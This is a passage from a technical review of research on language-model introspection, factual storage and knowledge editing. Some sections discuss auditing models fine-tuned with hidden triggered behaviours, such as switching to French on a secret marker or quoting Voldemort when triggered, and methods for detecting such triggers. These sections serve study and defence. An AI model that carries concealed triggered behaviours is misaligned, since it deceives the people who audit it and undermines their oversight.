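Many self-reports are harder to test, so their origin matters more. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes four criteria for an introspective report. It must be accurate. It must depend causally on the internal state it describes, unlike a model's statement that it is a transformer, which may only repeat its training. The influence must stay inside the model, which excludes a report that a reply is in French if the model produces it by reading the reply. Finally, the model must represent the state before putting it into words, so that the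 report isn't just a direct effect of the state on the text.

To test whether a model's reports depend causally on its hidden states, researchers add a known pattern to those states and ask the model whether it notices anything. In an example from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, they added the pattern for text in capital letters, and the model reported an overly intense, "high-volume" concept. According to Kutsyk and Zieliński, such reports succeeded in about 20% of trials, with no false alarms in the control runs. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), the model has to name the position of the change or answer "none". The visible text is the same either way, so it doesn't reveal the answer. These experiments show that a report can depend on a hidden state, but a state that lasts for one prompt is very different from a rule learned from hundreds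 of examples.

Making a learned behaviour arbitrary is a good control when testing whether models can describe it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a critical review, describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to make choices with randomly assigned priorities, such as those of a home buyer who cares a great deal about ceiling height and hardly at all about price. The models' reports of their priorities correlated with the real ones at 0.54 and 0.50. Training the models on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 in new domains. Common sense about how people choose can't explain these correlations, because the priorities were random. But the models might have stored a description of themselves during fine-tuning and retrieved it later, without inspecting how they make a choice.

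When researchers don't randomise, a generic guess can pass for self-knowledge. Suppose that a typical model answers "yes" to 70 of 100 questions and another model to 75 (invented figures). If the second model predicts 70 for itself, it will be nearly right, though its prediction captures nothing that distinguishes it from the typical model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) therefore scores only the deviation from the typical model, here +5, and concludes that deployed models lack this kind of self-knowledge. The paper adds that they might still acquire it, since nothing in their training selects for it.

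Comparisons between models give mixed results. In one experiment that *Agentic Large Language Models* describes, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that similarity between models largely explained the apparent advantage of self-report in that kind of test.

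Kutsyk and Zieliński have more direct evidence that reports depend on what a model has learned. They saved their French-switching model at five points during fine-tuning and trained a SAR adapter for each. The hit rate was at most 0.08 at the first two points, when the model had hardly learned to switch, and above 0.50 at the last three, when it switched reliably or nearly so. The fine-tuning data were the same throughout, so SAR was not just summarising them. Replacing the behaviour direction with a random one also removed the reports. But the checkpoint test covers only one behaviour and only reports of the effect, so it gives no reason to trust a report about the marker.

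Shenoy and colleagues also tested the adapter on two behaviours that were already in the base model when they trained the adapter. Every model in the training set had these behaviours, but they were never labelled. The adapter still named them in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added the same behaviours after training the adapter. This suggests that the adapter can detect more than recent changes to the weights. The researchers compare these results with the 0% rate without the adapter. It would be more informative to measure how often the adapter names these behaviours in models that lack them, especially since it tends to invent behaviours when attached to the base model.

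Learning a rule can make a model worse at stating it. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), fine-tuning taught a model to leave certain ingredients out of its recipes. Its compliance rose from 4% to 90%, but its score for listing the constraints on request fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The model still had some knowledge of the constraints, since its self-reports about individual ingredients were more accurate than a probe of its hidden states. An auditor would have learned more by asking about each ingredient than by asking for a list. Similarly, Shenoy and colleagues trained an adapter on yes-or-no questions, and its answers about whether a model had a particular behaviour were right over 90% of the time. Both results help an auditor who already has a condition in mind.

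### Why effects are easier to report than triggers

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, partly explain how models can describe their own behaviour. They fine-tuned models on behaviours such as making risky financial choices, without training them to report anything, and then asked the models about themselves. A rank-one adapter in a single layer, the smallest possible LoRA, was enough to produce self-descriptions that matched the training. The model trained on risky choices described itself as risk-seeking every time, as did one with a much larger adapter. Replacing the adapter with one fixed vector added to the hidden states produced the self-descriptions about as often.

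If fine-tuning mostly adds a constant push towards risk, that push is also present when someone asks the model about risk, so the model needs very little self-knowledge to report its preference. One of the test questions was whether the model preferred risk or safety, and a vector that favours risky options would plausibly favour the word "risk" too. The fourth criterion is meant to exclude this kind of leak. Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the vectors for risky choices and for insecure computer code pointed in nearly unrelated directions, so they had not found a general faculty of self-description.

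A push that is the same for every input can't represent a trigger. A model that switches to French when a marker appears needs something that stays off until then, and an auditor who doesn't know the marker will question the model while it is off. Kutsyk and Zieliński cite earlier work in which unaided self-reports became much worse when a behaviour depended on a narrow trigger. SAR avoids this problem by turning on the behaviour direction artificially, which may be why its reports contain the right effect but a made-up reason for it.

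Most fine-tuning has side effects that nobody planned, and these may have no single trigger. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 publicly available fine-tuned models and measured how much more or less willing each had become to comply with harmful requests, in 13 categories. If *e* is the average score for harmful compliance in a category, the change is

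Δ*e* = *e*(fine-tuned model) − *e*(base model).

Adapters trained to report these changes generalised to new models and new categories. The best adapter receives the base model's output and the change from fine-tuning as separate inputs, which made it more sensitive to the change. Even so, its final judgement of "safer" or "riskier" depended mainly on the original weights in the late feed-forward layers. The reports cover whole categories of request, so they describe something closer to a coarse reliability condition than to a trigger.

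An engineer can also look for a trigger without asking the model. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then rank new prompts by how much the two models still differ. One of their suspect models quotes the villain Voldemort when a user gushes about Harry Potter. The difference was largest for prompts that triggered the quotation, but it was also unusually large for similar prompts that did not. The ranking therefore only narrows the search to a group of related prompts, and the engineer has to test prompts from that group to find the exact condition.

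## Whether one stored fact lies behind many questions

Most of the methods so far assume that a fact is a single item. ROME searches for the key to the Space Needle's location, and ALOE trains one address per edit. The assumption holds in a database, where the row that gives Paris as the capital of France can answer an open question, a multiple-choice question or a true-or-false question. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, call this property task-invariance. If language models had it, a model that learned a fact once could use it in every kind of question it can handle, and an engineer would need only one address per fact. Researchers have tested for task-invariance by changing a question's direction, language and format.

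### Facts that work in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each. In one set the name always came before the description, and in another the description came first. They then asked about each fact in both directions:

| Order in training | Question in the same order (% right) | Question in the reverse order (% right) |
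|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

When the researchers gave the model a description, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models didn't help, and neither did training on other facts in both orders. Yet a model such as GPT-4 easily reverses a statement when the statement is in its prompt, so the problem is how training stores the fact rather than an inability to reverse it.

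The effect also seems to occur with real facts. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it correctly named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name Tom Cruise as her son. This evidence is weaker because Berglund and colleagues could not check how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training text.

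A fair test must also use the right inverse relation. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names doesn't always produce a valid question. For example, "A is taller than B" implies "B is shorter than A", not "B is taller than A".

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) note in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because many facts are rare. They trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the words in reverse order but names left intact, which made the models much better at reversed questions. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that regularising the training data is enough, even for a transformer with one layer. The curse is therefore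 avoidable in models that read from left to right.

A model that can answer questions about a fact in both directions might still store it as two separate entries. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models trained to fill in hidden words, which can answer reversed questions about facts they saw in only one order. One such model, with 340 million parameters, correctly answered 86.4% of reversed questions about fictional celebrities. When the name that the reversed question asks for was never hidden during training, so that the model was never trained to predict it, accuracy fell to zero on all three datasets where the researchers could run this test.

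Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the feed-forward activations for a fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, and a linear classifier could not find a consistent step from one to the other. They concluded that the models probably store two entries. But they measured the activations at the point where the model produces its answer, and the two questions have different answers, so the activations could differ even if both questions had used the same entry in an earlier layer.

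### How varied text makes a fact usable

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, asked when a model can use a fact it has memorised. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, and trained small models from scratch on biographies of these people. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

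A companion paper, also called *Physics of Language Models* (2023), compared models trained on one biography per person with models trained on five, which were worded differently and had their sentences shuffled. The first group answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly, and the second answered 96.6%. The first group had memorised the biographies and could complete them, so the facts were in the weights, but the models usually couldn't use them to answer questions.

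Probes of the hidden states suggest why. After training on varied biographies, a nearly linear probe could read a person's attributes from the hidden state at the name. After training on one biography per person, the information was spread over the other words of the text. If every biography of Anya Briar Forger gives her birthday, birth city and university before her major, a model can learn to produce "Communications" only after those three facts. The access condition for her major then includes the three preceding sentences, which a question containing only her name doesn't supply.

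Giving some people several varied biographies also improved answers about people who had only one biography. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), a later study of similar biographies, again found that random sentence order was critical and that some variety in wording was necessary.

Another of Allen-Zhu and Li's results supports the database picture. When they mixed questions about half of the people into the original training instead of adding them afterwards, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though its training included only one biography per person and no questions about that half. It must have learned from the first group how to answer questions, then applied that to facts it had stored from the second group's biographies.

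### The same fact in two languages

The database picture does worst across languages. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, added 2,048 invented facts to the training text of bilingual models, for example that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They controlled how often each fact appeared in each language, and fitted

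accuracy in A = α + β_A × (exposures in A) + β_B × (exposures in B).

The ratio 100 × β_B/β_A measures how much seeing a fact in language B helps with questions in language A, as a percentage of how much seeing it in A helps. A perfectly shared store would score 100%. If 100 English exposures raised accuracy on English questions by 10 points and 100 Arabic exposures raised it by 0.09 points, the score would be 0.9%. An English–Arabic model with 360 million parameters scored 0.9%, averaged over both directions. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 5.9%.

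English and Arabic differ in many ways, so Gaber and colleagues also trained models on two copies of English that differed only in their token numbers. If "bicycle" was token 500 in the first copy, it had a separate number in the second. The score was −2.6%, which is effectively zero, so the models had learned the same language twice without sharing facts between the copies. A 7-billion-parameter model did no better.

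The models shared facts between the two copies once the copies had enough in common. The score was 8.6% when the researchers forced each pair of matching tokens to share 20% of their input vectors, and 82.7% when they raised this to 50%. These were fairly small models trained on invented facts, and a large commercial model may share more. But a failure to understand the question can't easily explain the results with two Englishes, since the models could answer the same question in the copy where they had learned the fact.

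### Encoded but not recalled

Nobody can control the training text of a finished commercial model in this way, so in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested such models through their answers alone. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They collected more than 4 million answers from 13 models.

Each question's grade *g*(*q*) is the share of right answers among eight attempts, excluding answers that the grader could not mark right or wrong. A fact counts as encoded if *g*(*q*) is above 0.5 on at least one of two prompts that reproduce the original Wikipedia passage up to the missing answer. The model has to continue the passage in one prompt, and the other ends with a question. A fact counts as known if *g*(*q*) is above 0.5 on all four ordinary questions, two in each direction.

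One of the facts is that the rock band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. The scores here are invented:

| Prompt | Right answers out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Passage about Oasis, cut off before the name of the venue | 7 |
| Where did Oasis play their first gig? | 8 |
| Where was Oasis's first show? | 7 |
| Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club? | 2 |
| Who played their first show at the Boardwalk club? | 5 |

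The model encodes the fact, because it completes the passage seven times out of eight. But the fact doesn't count as known, because the model scores only 0.25 on one of the four questions. If that score rose to 0.75 when the model was allowed to reason first, and its scores on the other questions stayed above 0.5, Calderon and colleagues would classify the fact as recalled with thinking.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the reasoning models encoded but did not know directly, compared with at most about 20% of the facts they did not encode. This gap suggests that the encoding test detects a real difference between the two groups of facts.

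The definitions account for part of the gap, since a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after four. If a model passed each question with a probability of 0.93, independently of the others, it would know only 0.93⁴, or about 75%, of the facts. But its failures would then be spread evenly across facts, whereas GPT-5 failed more often on facts from less popular pages. It encoded 98% of the facts from the most popular pages and 91% of those from the least popular. Among the encoded facts, it recalled 78% and 53%, respectively.

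Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions that copied Wikipedia's wording and more natural versions. For these models, ordinary rewording has little effect on average, and the direction of the question matters more.

### Recognising an answer without producing it

Reversed questions were not harder in multiple-choice form. With thinking disabled, GPT-5 scored 83% on direct questions and 74% on reversed ones when it had to produce the answer, but 86% and 91% when it chose from four options. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models store the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

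Another explanation is that if "Oasis" is among the options, the model can check where each band first played, which uses only the forward association. Thinking cut GPT-5's gap between the two directions from 9 points to 2, and it may work in a similar way, by letting the model suggest bands and check them. Both explanations imply that one stored item can serve more than one kind of question. But if the second is right, the model can't recall the band directly from the club, and the options help by supplying the band's name, which the question left out.

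Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for knowledge that a model doesn't express. They put about 1,700 questions to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and added the correct answer if it was missing. They then scored every answer in several ways. Some scores used the model's output probabilities, including the probability it gave to an answer being true. Another came from a linear probe of the hidden state, trained on different facts. They compared the scoring methods using *K*, the share of right–wrong answer pairs for a question in which the right answer scores higher. This is much like an AUC calculated within each question.

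When asked which company makes the Volvo B58, Gemma 2 9B strongly favoured "BMW", since B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The list of possible answers had two right ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, so there were eight ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The probabilities of generating each answer ranked the right answer higher in 3 of the 8 pairs. The model's own true-or-false judgements did so in 5, and the probe did so in all 8.

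Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge when an internal score ranks answers better than any score based on its outputs. On average, the probe's *K* was 40% higher than the best output score's, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

A stricter test would also include wrong answers that the model never produces. The current test compares the missing correct answer only with the model's own guesses, so the probe might be detecting some other difference between them. Still, the average gap across all questions makes it likely that the weights contain usable information that doesn't appear in the model's answers. This could be a single fact that the model rarely retrieves when generating an answer, or a partial copy that is good enough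 for judging an answer but not for producing it.

### Different parameters for different tasks

Elhelo and colleagues tried to distinguish between these possibilities by following facts through training and then searching the weights. They took 230 facts, such as capitals and the instruments people play, and asked about each in six formats: sentence completion, filling in a blank, an open question, multiple choice, choosing the incorrect option, and true or false. They tested OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developers publish intermediate versions, at 105 points in its training.

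If *E*(*f*, *t*) is the first point at which the model reliably retrieves fact *f* in format *t*, a shared store predicts that

*E*(*f*, *t*) ≤ max(first point at which *f* works in any other format, first point at which the model is competent at *t*).

The model became competent at multiple choice at step 99,000. If it could already answer an open question about the capital of France at step 90,000, it should have been able to choose Paris from a list by step 99,000. In 47.9% of 1,031 usable fact-format combinations, the fact appeared late in that format or never appeared. The figure for a 32-billion-parameter model was 50.3%, though it fell to 33.5% when the researchers required higher confidence before counting a fact as retrieved.

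A single store could explain some of these delays if a weakly stored fact is enough to pick an answer from a list but not to produce it. Facts that had appeared in multiple choice or its negative version usually did not carry over on time to other formats, except true-or-false questions, where they did better. Facts that had appeared in completion carried over on time in 62% to 94% of cases, depending on the target format. Weak storage doesn't easily explain the other 6% to 38%, which the model could produce but failed to use on time in another format.

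The researchers next looked for the parameters behind each combination of fact and format, in four finished models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. For each combination, such as the capital of France as an open question, an optimiser selected a set of attention heads and feed-forward neurons that should meet four requirements:

1. **Necessity.** Switching the set off reduces the model's accuracy on that combination to chance.
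2. **Sufficiency.** The researchers replace "France" with a meaningless placeholder and restore only the set's original activations, as in causal tracing. The model should then answer "Paris" again.
3. **Specificity.** Neither intervention affects other facts in the same format, or the same fact in other formats.
4. **Sparsity.** The set is as small as possible.

The optimiser found such sets throughout. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off a set lowered accuracy on its own combination by 29% to 89%, and accuracy on everything else by at most 8%. Restoring the activations recovered 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy. These figures come from wordings the optimiser had not seen.

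The main search prevented the sets for one fact from overlapping, but they barely overlapped even without that rule. Neuron sets averaged 0.05 on the overlap measure that SCAN uses, about what two sets of 100 with 10 in common would score. Random sets from the same layers scored 0.004, so there may be a small shared core.

### A shared store that the search would miss

Elhelo and colleagues consider the objection that all formats use one store and differ only in the circuits that read from it. They reply that switching off a reading circuit should then damage every fact in that format, and switching off the store should damage the fact in every format, but they saw neither effect.

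But the specificity requirement penalises the optimiser for choosing any component whose loss damages the fact in other formats, so the search would tend to avoid a shared store. The sufficiency test doesn't rule out a shared store either, because the researchers restore activations from a normal run of the model. Earlier layers in that run may already have retrieved "Paris" from a shared store, and the selected neurons may only be passing it on. The experiments therefore show that parts of the route to an answer are specific to both the fact and the format, but not that each format has its own copy of the fact.

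The researchers also argue that the distinction makes no difference, because a reading circuit specific to one fact already encodes that fact. But it matters to someone who wants to correct the fact, because if every route starts from one store, she can change that store. Allen-Zhu and Li's mixed training also shows that a model can learn a general way of reading facts, since their model answered questions about people it had never been asked about.

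Reasoning in words seems to connect the formats. On questions about which country a landmark is in, switching off a format's own set lowered Gemma-2-9B's direct accuracy by 20% to 72%, but only by 12% to 30% when the model reasoned first. Switching off the most damaging set from another format lowered direct accuracy by at most 8%, but lowered accuracy with reasoning by 11% to 31%. Elhelo and colleagues conclude that reasoning draws on the parameters of several formats. On a multiple-choice question, for example, the model might first write a sentence that names the country and then choose the matching option. Written reasoning similarly helped the model in Cai and colleagues' tests reach edited table rows.

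Part of the contrast probably comes from the method. The optimiser selected each set to damage direct answers in one format and leave direct answers in other formats intact. Its objective did not cover answers with reasoning, so for those one would expect less damage in the set's own format and more in the others. The losses in other formats are still large enough to suggest that reasoning uses these components.

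### Telling one item from several copies

A model could give the same pattern of right and wrong answers whether it stores one fact with many access conditions or several partial copies of that fact. If it fails a reversed question, it may have no path from the club to Oasis, or it may need a second entry that it never stored during training. The evidence for separate entries is strongest for languages, at least in small models, because facts failed to transfer even between two identical copies of English. Ordinary rewordings seem more likely to draw on a single stored fact, provided the training text was varied. The evidence on direction and format fits either account.

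Elhelo and colleagues suggest repeating their search within one format, each time excluding the components already found. If the search kept finding new sets that were necessary and sufficient for the same combination, the separate sets would be a sign of general redundancy rather than storage by format.

A more direct test would reverse their specificity requirement. The optimiser would search for a small set of components whose removal damages a fact in every format, direction and language but leaves other facts intact. Those other facts would have to include some about France, such as its official language, because otherwise components that merely recognise the name "France" would also pass. Finding such sets would be good evidence for a shared store. If thorough searches kept failing, separate copies would seem more likely.

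Gaber and colleagues' measure could provide a second test if applied to question formats instead of languages. Researchers could add invented facts to the training text, some as plain statements and some as multiple-choice questions, and estimate how much one exposure to a fact as a statement helps the model answer a multiple-choice question about it. A score near zero would suggest that the model stores the fact separately for each format. A score near 100% would be harder to interpret, because one exposure might store several copies of the fact, and only the search for shared components could rule that out.

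## Whether an edited fact stays in bounds and carries its consequences

If a model keeps several partial copies of a fact, an engineer who edits one copy leaves the others alone, and some questions will still get the old answer. If other facts use the same weights, the edit will also change answers that it should have left alone. Researchers can look for both faults by asking a range of questions after an edit. Suppose an engineer changes the birthplace of Nora Vale, an invented cellist in a Geneva orchestra, from Lyon to Turin:

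| Question after the edit | Right answer | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Where was Nora Vale born? | Turin | Efficacy |
| What is Nora Vale's birthplace? | Turin | Generalisation |
| In which country was Nora Vale born? | Italy | Portability |
| Which cellist in the Geneva orchestra was born in Turin? | Nora Vale | Portability |
| What instrument does Nora Vale play? | The cello, as before | Locality |

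In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) define portability broadly enough to include implied facts, aliases and reversed relations. The reversed question needs the clue about the orchestra because many people come from Turin.

Locality questions are often too easy. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces QAEdit, a set of 19,249 edits built from three collections of ordinary questions. One edit concerns Grete Stern's husband, and its locality question is about the date of a London clock tower. An editing method could pass that test and still damage everything else the model has stored about Stern.

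### Early tests of consequences

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) called the further changes that an edit implies "ripple effects" and introduced the RippleEdits benchmark to test them. The leading editing methods of the time often failed to make those changes. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked best.

*MQuAKE* (2023) tested edited models on questions that follow a chain of facts for two to four steps and depend on one or more edits. Some edits were invented, and others reflected real changes over time. When researchers edited the real changes into GPT-J, the model recalled the new facts almost perfectly with every method except fine-tuning. But its accuracy on the multi-step questions fell well below the unedited model's, and fell further when they made more edits at once. Having the model write out its steps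 helped a great deal.

Whether the question contains the subject's name may explain part of this. ROME's entry responds to the hidden state at the end of the name. "In which country is Nora Vale's birthplace?" contains the name, but "Where was the Geneva orchestra's first cellist born?" does not. The model has to identify the cellist as Vale, and may do so only after the layer that holds the edited entry. Written steps may help by putting the name into the text, as they seem to with EngramEdit. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separately tests 240 questions that use the edited fact in the first step and 359 that use it in the second.

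A model can also get the final answer right without using the edit. If the edit had changed Vale's birthplace from Lyon to Paris, a model that ignored it would still answer "France". *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore counts a question as solved only if every intermediate answer is also right.

Another explanation is that edits spread by similarity inside the model rather than by logical consequence. Let *g*₁ be the gradient of the model's error on the edited fact and *g*₂ the gradient of its error on a related fact. A small training step of size η on the first fact changes the error on the second by about −η *g*₁·*g*₂. If the two gradients are nearly perpendicular, training the model to answer "Turin" for Vale's city of birth barely changes its error on "Italy" for the country. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) proposes gradient similarity as an indicator of whether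 the model will also update the facts that an edit implies. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes ripple effects mainly to correlations in the model's internal space. On either account, an edit to Vale's birthplace could change an unrelated fact and fail to change one that follows from the edit.

### When the model writes its own answer

Most early scores came from teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer word by word. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the model predicts all the answer's tokens in a single pass, and none depends on the model's earlier predictions. Suppose the right answer is "Horacio Coppola" but the edited model would have begun with "Walter". The test still supplies "Horacio" before checking the next word, so the model can get half credit for predicting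 "Coppola".

Yang and colleagues let the edited models answer freely and had another language model judge their answers. They applied six editors to Llama-2-7B-chat, one edit at a time, on questions the model had got wrong. The average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in the usual kind of test. The new questions were not the main cause of the drop, since the average across three models also fell on two older question sets, from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact and from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE.

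To find the cause, they changed one part of the scoring at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama-3-8B. FT-M is a fine-tuning method, and the other editors appeared in earlier sections:

| Scoring (% success) | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 100 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Model writes its own tokens, cut at the right answer's length | 100 | 96.7 | 92.9 | 99.6 | 76.5 |
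| The same, but a judge model marks the answer | 100 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 99.2 | 70.0 |
| The same, but the model decides where to stop | 20.2 | 47.8 | 46.1 | 30.1 | 4.6 |

For these bare questions, teacher forcing hid only a small part of the failure. Most of it appeared when the model had to end its own answer. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model gave the right name and then kept repeating it. Others continued with irrelevant or false statements. A model that answers "Turin Turin Turin" has applied the edit, even though a user would rightly call the answer a failure. The free-answer scores are therefore a good guide to whether an edited model is usable, but they probably understate how many questions it applies the new fact to.

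Even an ordinary instruction placed before a question can put the question outside an edit's scope. When the model generated its own tokens, up to the length of the correct answer, adding an instruction lowered GRACE's score from 99.6% to 3.6%, presumably because the instruction moved the activation outside the stored radius.

Repeated editing gave much worse results. After 1,000 successive edits, free-answer success averaged 9.3% across the methods and three models. WISE scored 80.2% on Llama-2-7B-chat under the old scoring, but only 19.5% when the model answered freely. FT-M kept the most new facts, 40.5% on average, but its locality ranged from 0.4% to 20.4%. In a smaller test, Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to add 100 facts in five batches of 20, and the model lost facts from the first batch as they added later batches.

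### Small changes in weak directions

Ren and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for this damage. A feed-forward layer computes *h* = φ(*Wx*), and an edit adds a small matrix Δ*W* to *W*. Take the outputs for *n* ordinary inputs, subtract their average, and make them the columns of a matrix *H*. The singular value decomposition *H* = *U*Σ*Vᵀ* gives a set of perpendicular directions *u*₁, *u*₂, … and a number σ*ₖ* for each. Ordinary outputs typically vary by σ*ₖ*/√*n* along direction *uₖ*. If the edit moves an output by Δ*h*, the movement along *uₖ* is *cₖ* = *uₖᵀ*Δ*h*, and the relative change is

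*Rₖ* = |*cₖ*| / (σ*ₖ*/√*n*) = √*n* |*cₖ*| / σ*ₖ*.

When *Rₖ* is 1, the edit moves the output along that direction as much as ordinary text does.

The measurements of these quantities used 100,000 text samples. In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value was 194.1 and the smallest was 0.00000338. Dividing each by √*n*, about 316, shows that ordinary outputs vary by 0.61 along the strongest direction and by roughly a hundred-millionth along the weakest. An edit that moves an output by 0.01 along both gives *R* = 0.016 for the strongest direction and about 940,000 for the weakest. ROME's formula does not prevent this, because its factor *C*⁻¹ protects common inputs but does not restrict the direction in which the output moves.

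The changes from successive edits add up. In the worst case, every edit pushes the same way, and the relative change after *T* edits is *T* times the change after one. If the pushes had random signs, the relative change would grow roughly with √*T*, so 100 edits would produce about 10 times the change from one.

The argument rests on three assumptions:

- The singular values fall away steeply, which Ren and colleagues call dimensional collapse.
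- Each edit is small enough for a linear approximation of φ to be informative.
- The directions *uₖ* stay roughly fixed over a short run of edits.

They add that a large *Rₖ* signals risk but does not by itself imply a wrong answer, since a weak direction may carry nothing important. They call the framework a falsifiable hypothesis.

Their own measurements give it mixed support. The effective rank, a measure of how many directions the outputs use, was 76% to 80% of the maximum in the layers they list from 5 to 25, and fell to 25% only in the last layer. The most extreme distortion also comes from one direction. After a single MEMIT edit, the mean *Rₖ* in layer 5 was 339 and the largest was 1.38 million. Averaged over the layer's 4,096 directions, that one value contributes 337 of the 339.

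The measure also fails to separate the editors that last from those that collapse. In the listed layers, from 5 to 30, one edit with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit pushed *Rₖ* above 1 in over 99.9% of directions. The figures for the three editors were almost identical, although AlphaEdit keeps working after far more edits. With MEND, which uses a trained network to predict the weight changes, *Rₖ* exceeded 1 in at most 0.34% of directions on the same model. Yet MEND's performance reached zero so quickly that the researchers left it out of their correlation analysis.

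Some of the measurements may be noisy. One score compares the 2,000 strongest directions before and after editing, and a score of 1 means no change. Under AlphaEdit, the score was 0.003 after the first edit, 0.940 after the second and 0.002 after the fourth. If damage accumulates with each edit, the score should not rise after the second.

As edits accumulated, a higher *Rₖ* was associated with lower efficacy for MEMIT (rank correlation −0.96) and ROME (−0.86), but only weakly for AlphaEdit (−0.20). The strong correlations don't establish that a higher *Rₖ* reduces efficacy, because both quantities change with the number of edits and would be correlated even if *Rₖ* had no effect. A better test would compare edits of equal size, some confined to weak directions and others to strong ones.

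### A simple retrieval baseline

The experiments in the same paper are more persuasive than the theory. Ren and colleagues let the models answer freely and used a judge model whose verdicts matched human ones in 96% of 250 sampled cases. They compared the editors with SCR (Selective Contextual Reasoning), a retrieval system that stores new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after adding all the facts in ZsRE one after another:

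| Method | Efficacy (%) | Generalisation (%) | Locality (%) | Portability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| ROME | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 2.8 | 2.5 | 10.3 | 2.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| GRACE | 60.3 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| SCR | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 |

The locality scores must be the share of unrelated questions that the model answers correctly, because the unedited model scores only 14.3% and would score 100% under the usual definition. AlphaEdit's 8.4% therefore means that the model kept about 59% of its original accuracy on those questions. This is a serious loss, but not the near-total loss that 8.4% would mean under the usual definition.

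SCR had the best average score on both sets of single facts, for each of three general models and a reasoning model. But on WikiData counterfactuals, WISE had better locality on two models, and SCR lowered Llama-2-7B-chat's accuracy on unrelated questions from 29.7% to 11.6%. So putting a readable fact in the prompt can also affect answers to questions it has no bearing on. SCR also missed more than half of the portability questions in the table, and its retrieval step slows every answer, which editing the weights does not.

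### Training on text that takes the new fact for granted

People seldom learn that a company has a new chief executive from one bare sentence. They read reports that give the circumstances, and later articles that take the appointment for granted. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, train models in a similar way:

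1. A language model writes a short background story about the change, such as the appointment of the invented Robert Sterling as head of McDonald's.
2. The model that is to learn the fact lists related things it already knows, such as the company's slogan, and writes questions that need both. One example is "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?"
3. A teacher copy of the model answers with the story in its prompt. A student copy with a trainable adapter learns to give the same answers, usually without seeing the story.

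If *c* is the story, *q* a question and *r* a response, training minimises the divergence

*D*_KL(*p*_teacher(*r* | *c*, *q*) ‖ *p*_student(*r* | *q*)).

This is zero when the student, without the story, gives every response the same probability as the teacher that has read it.

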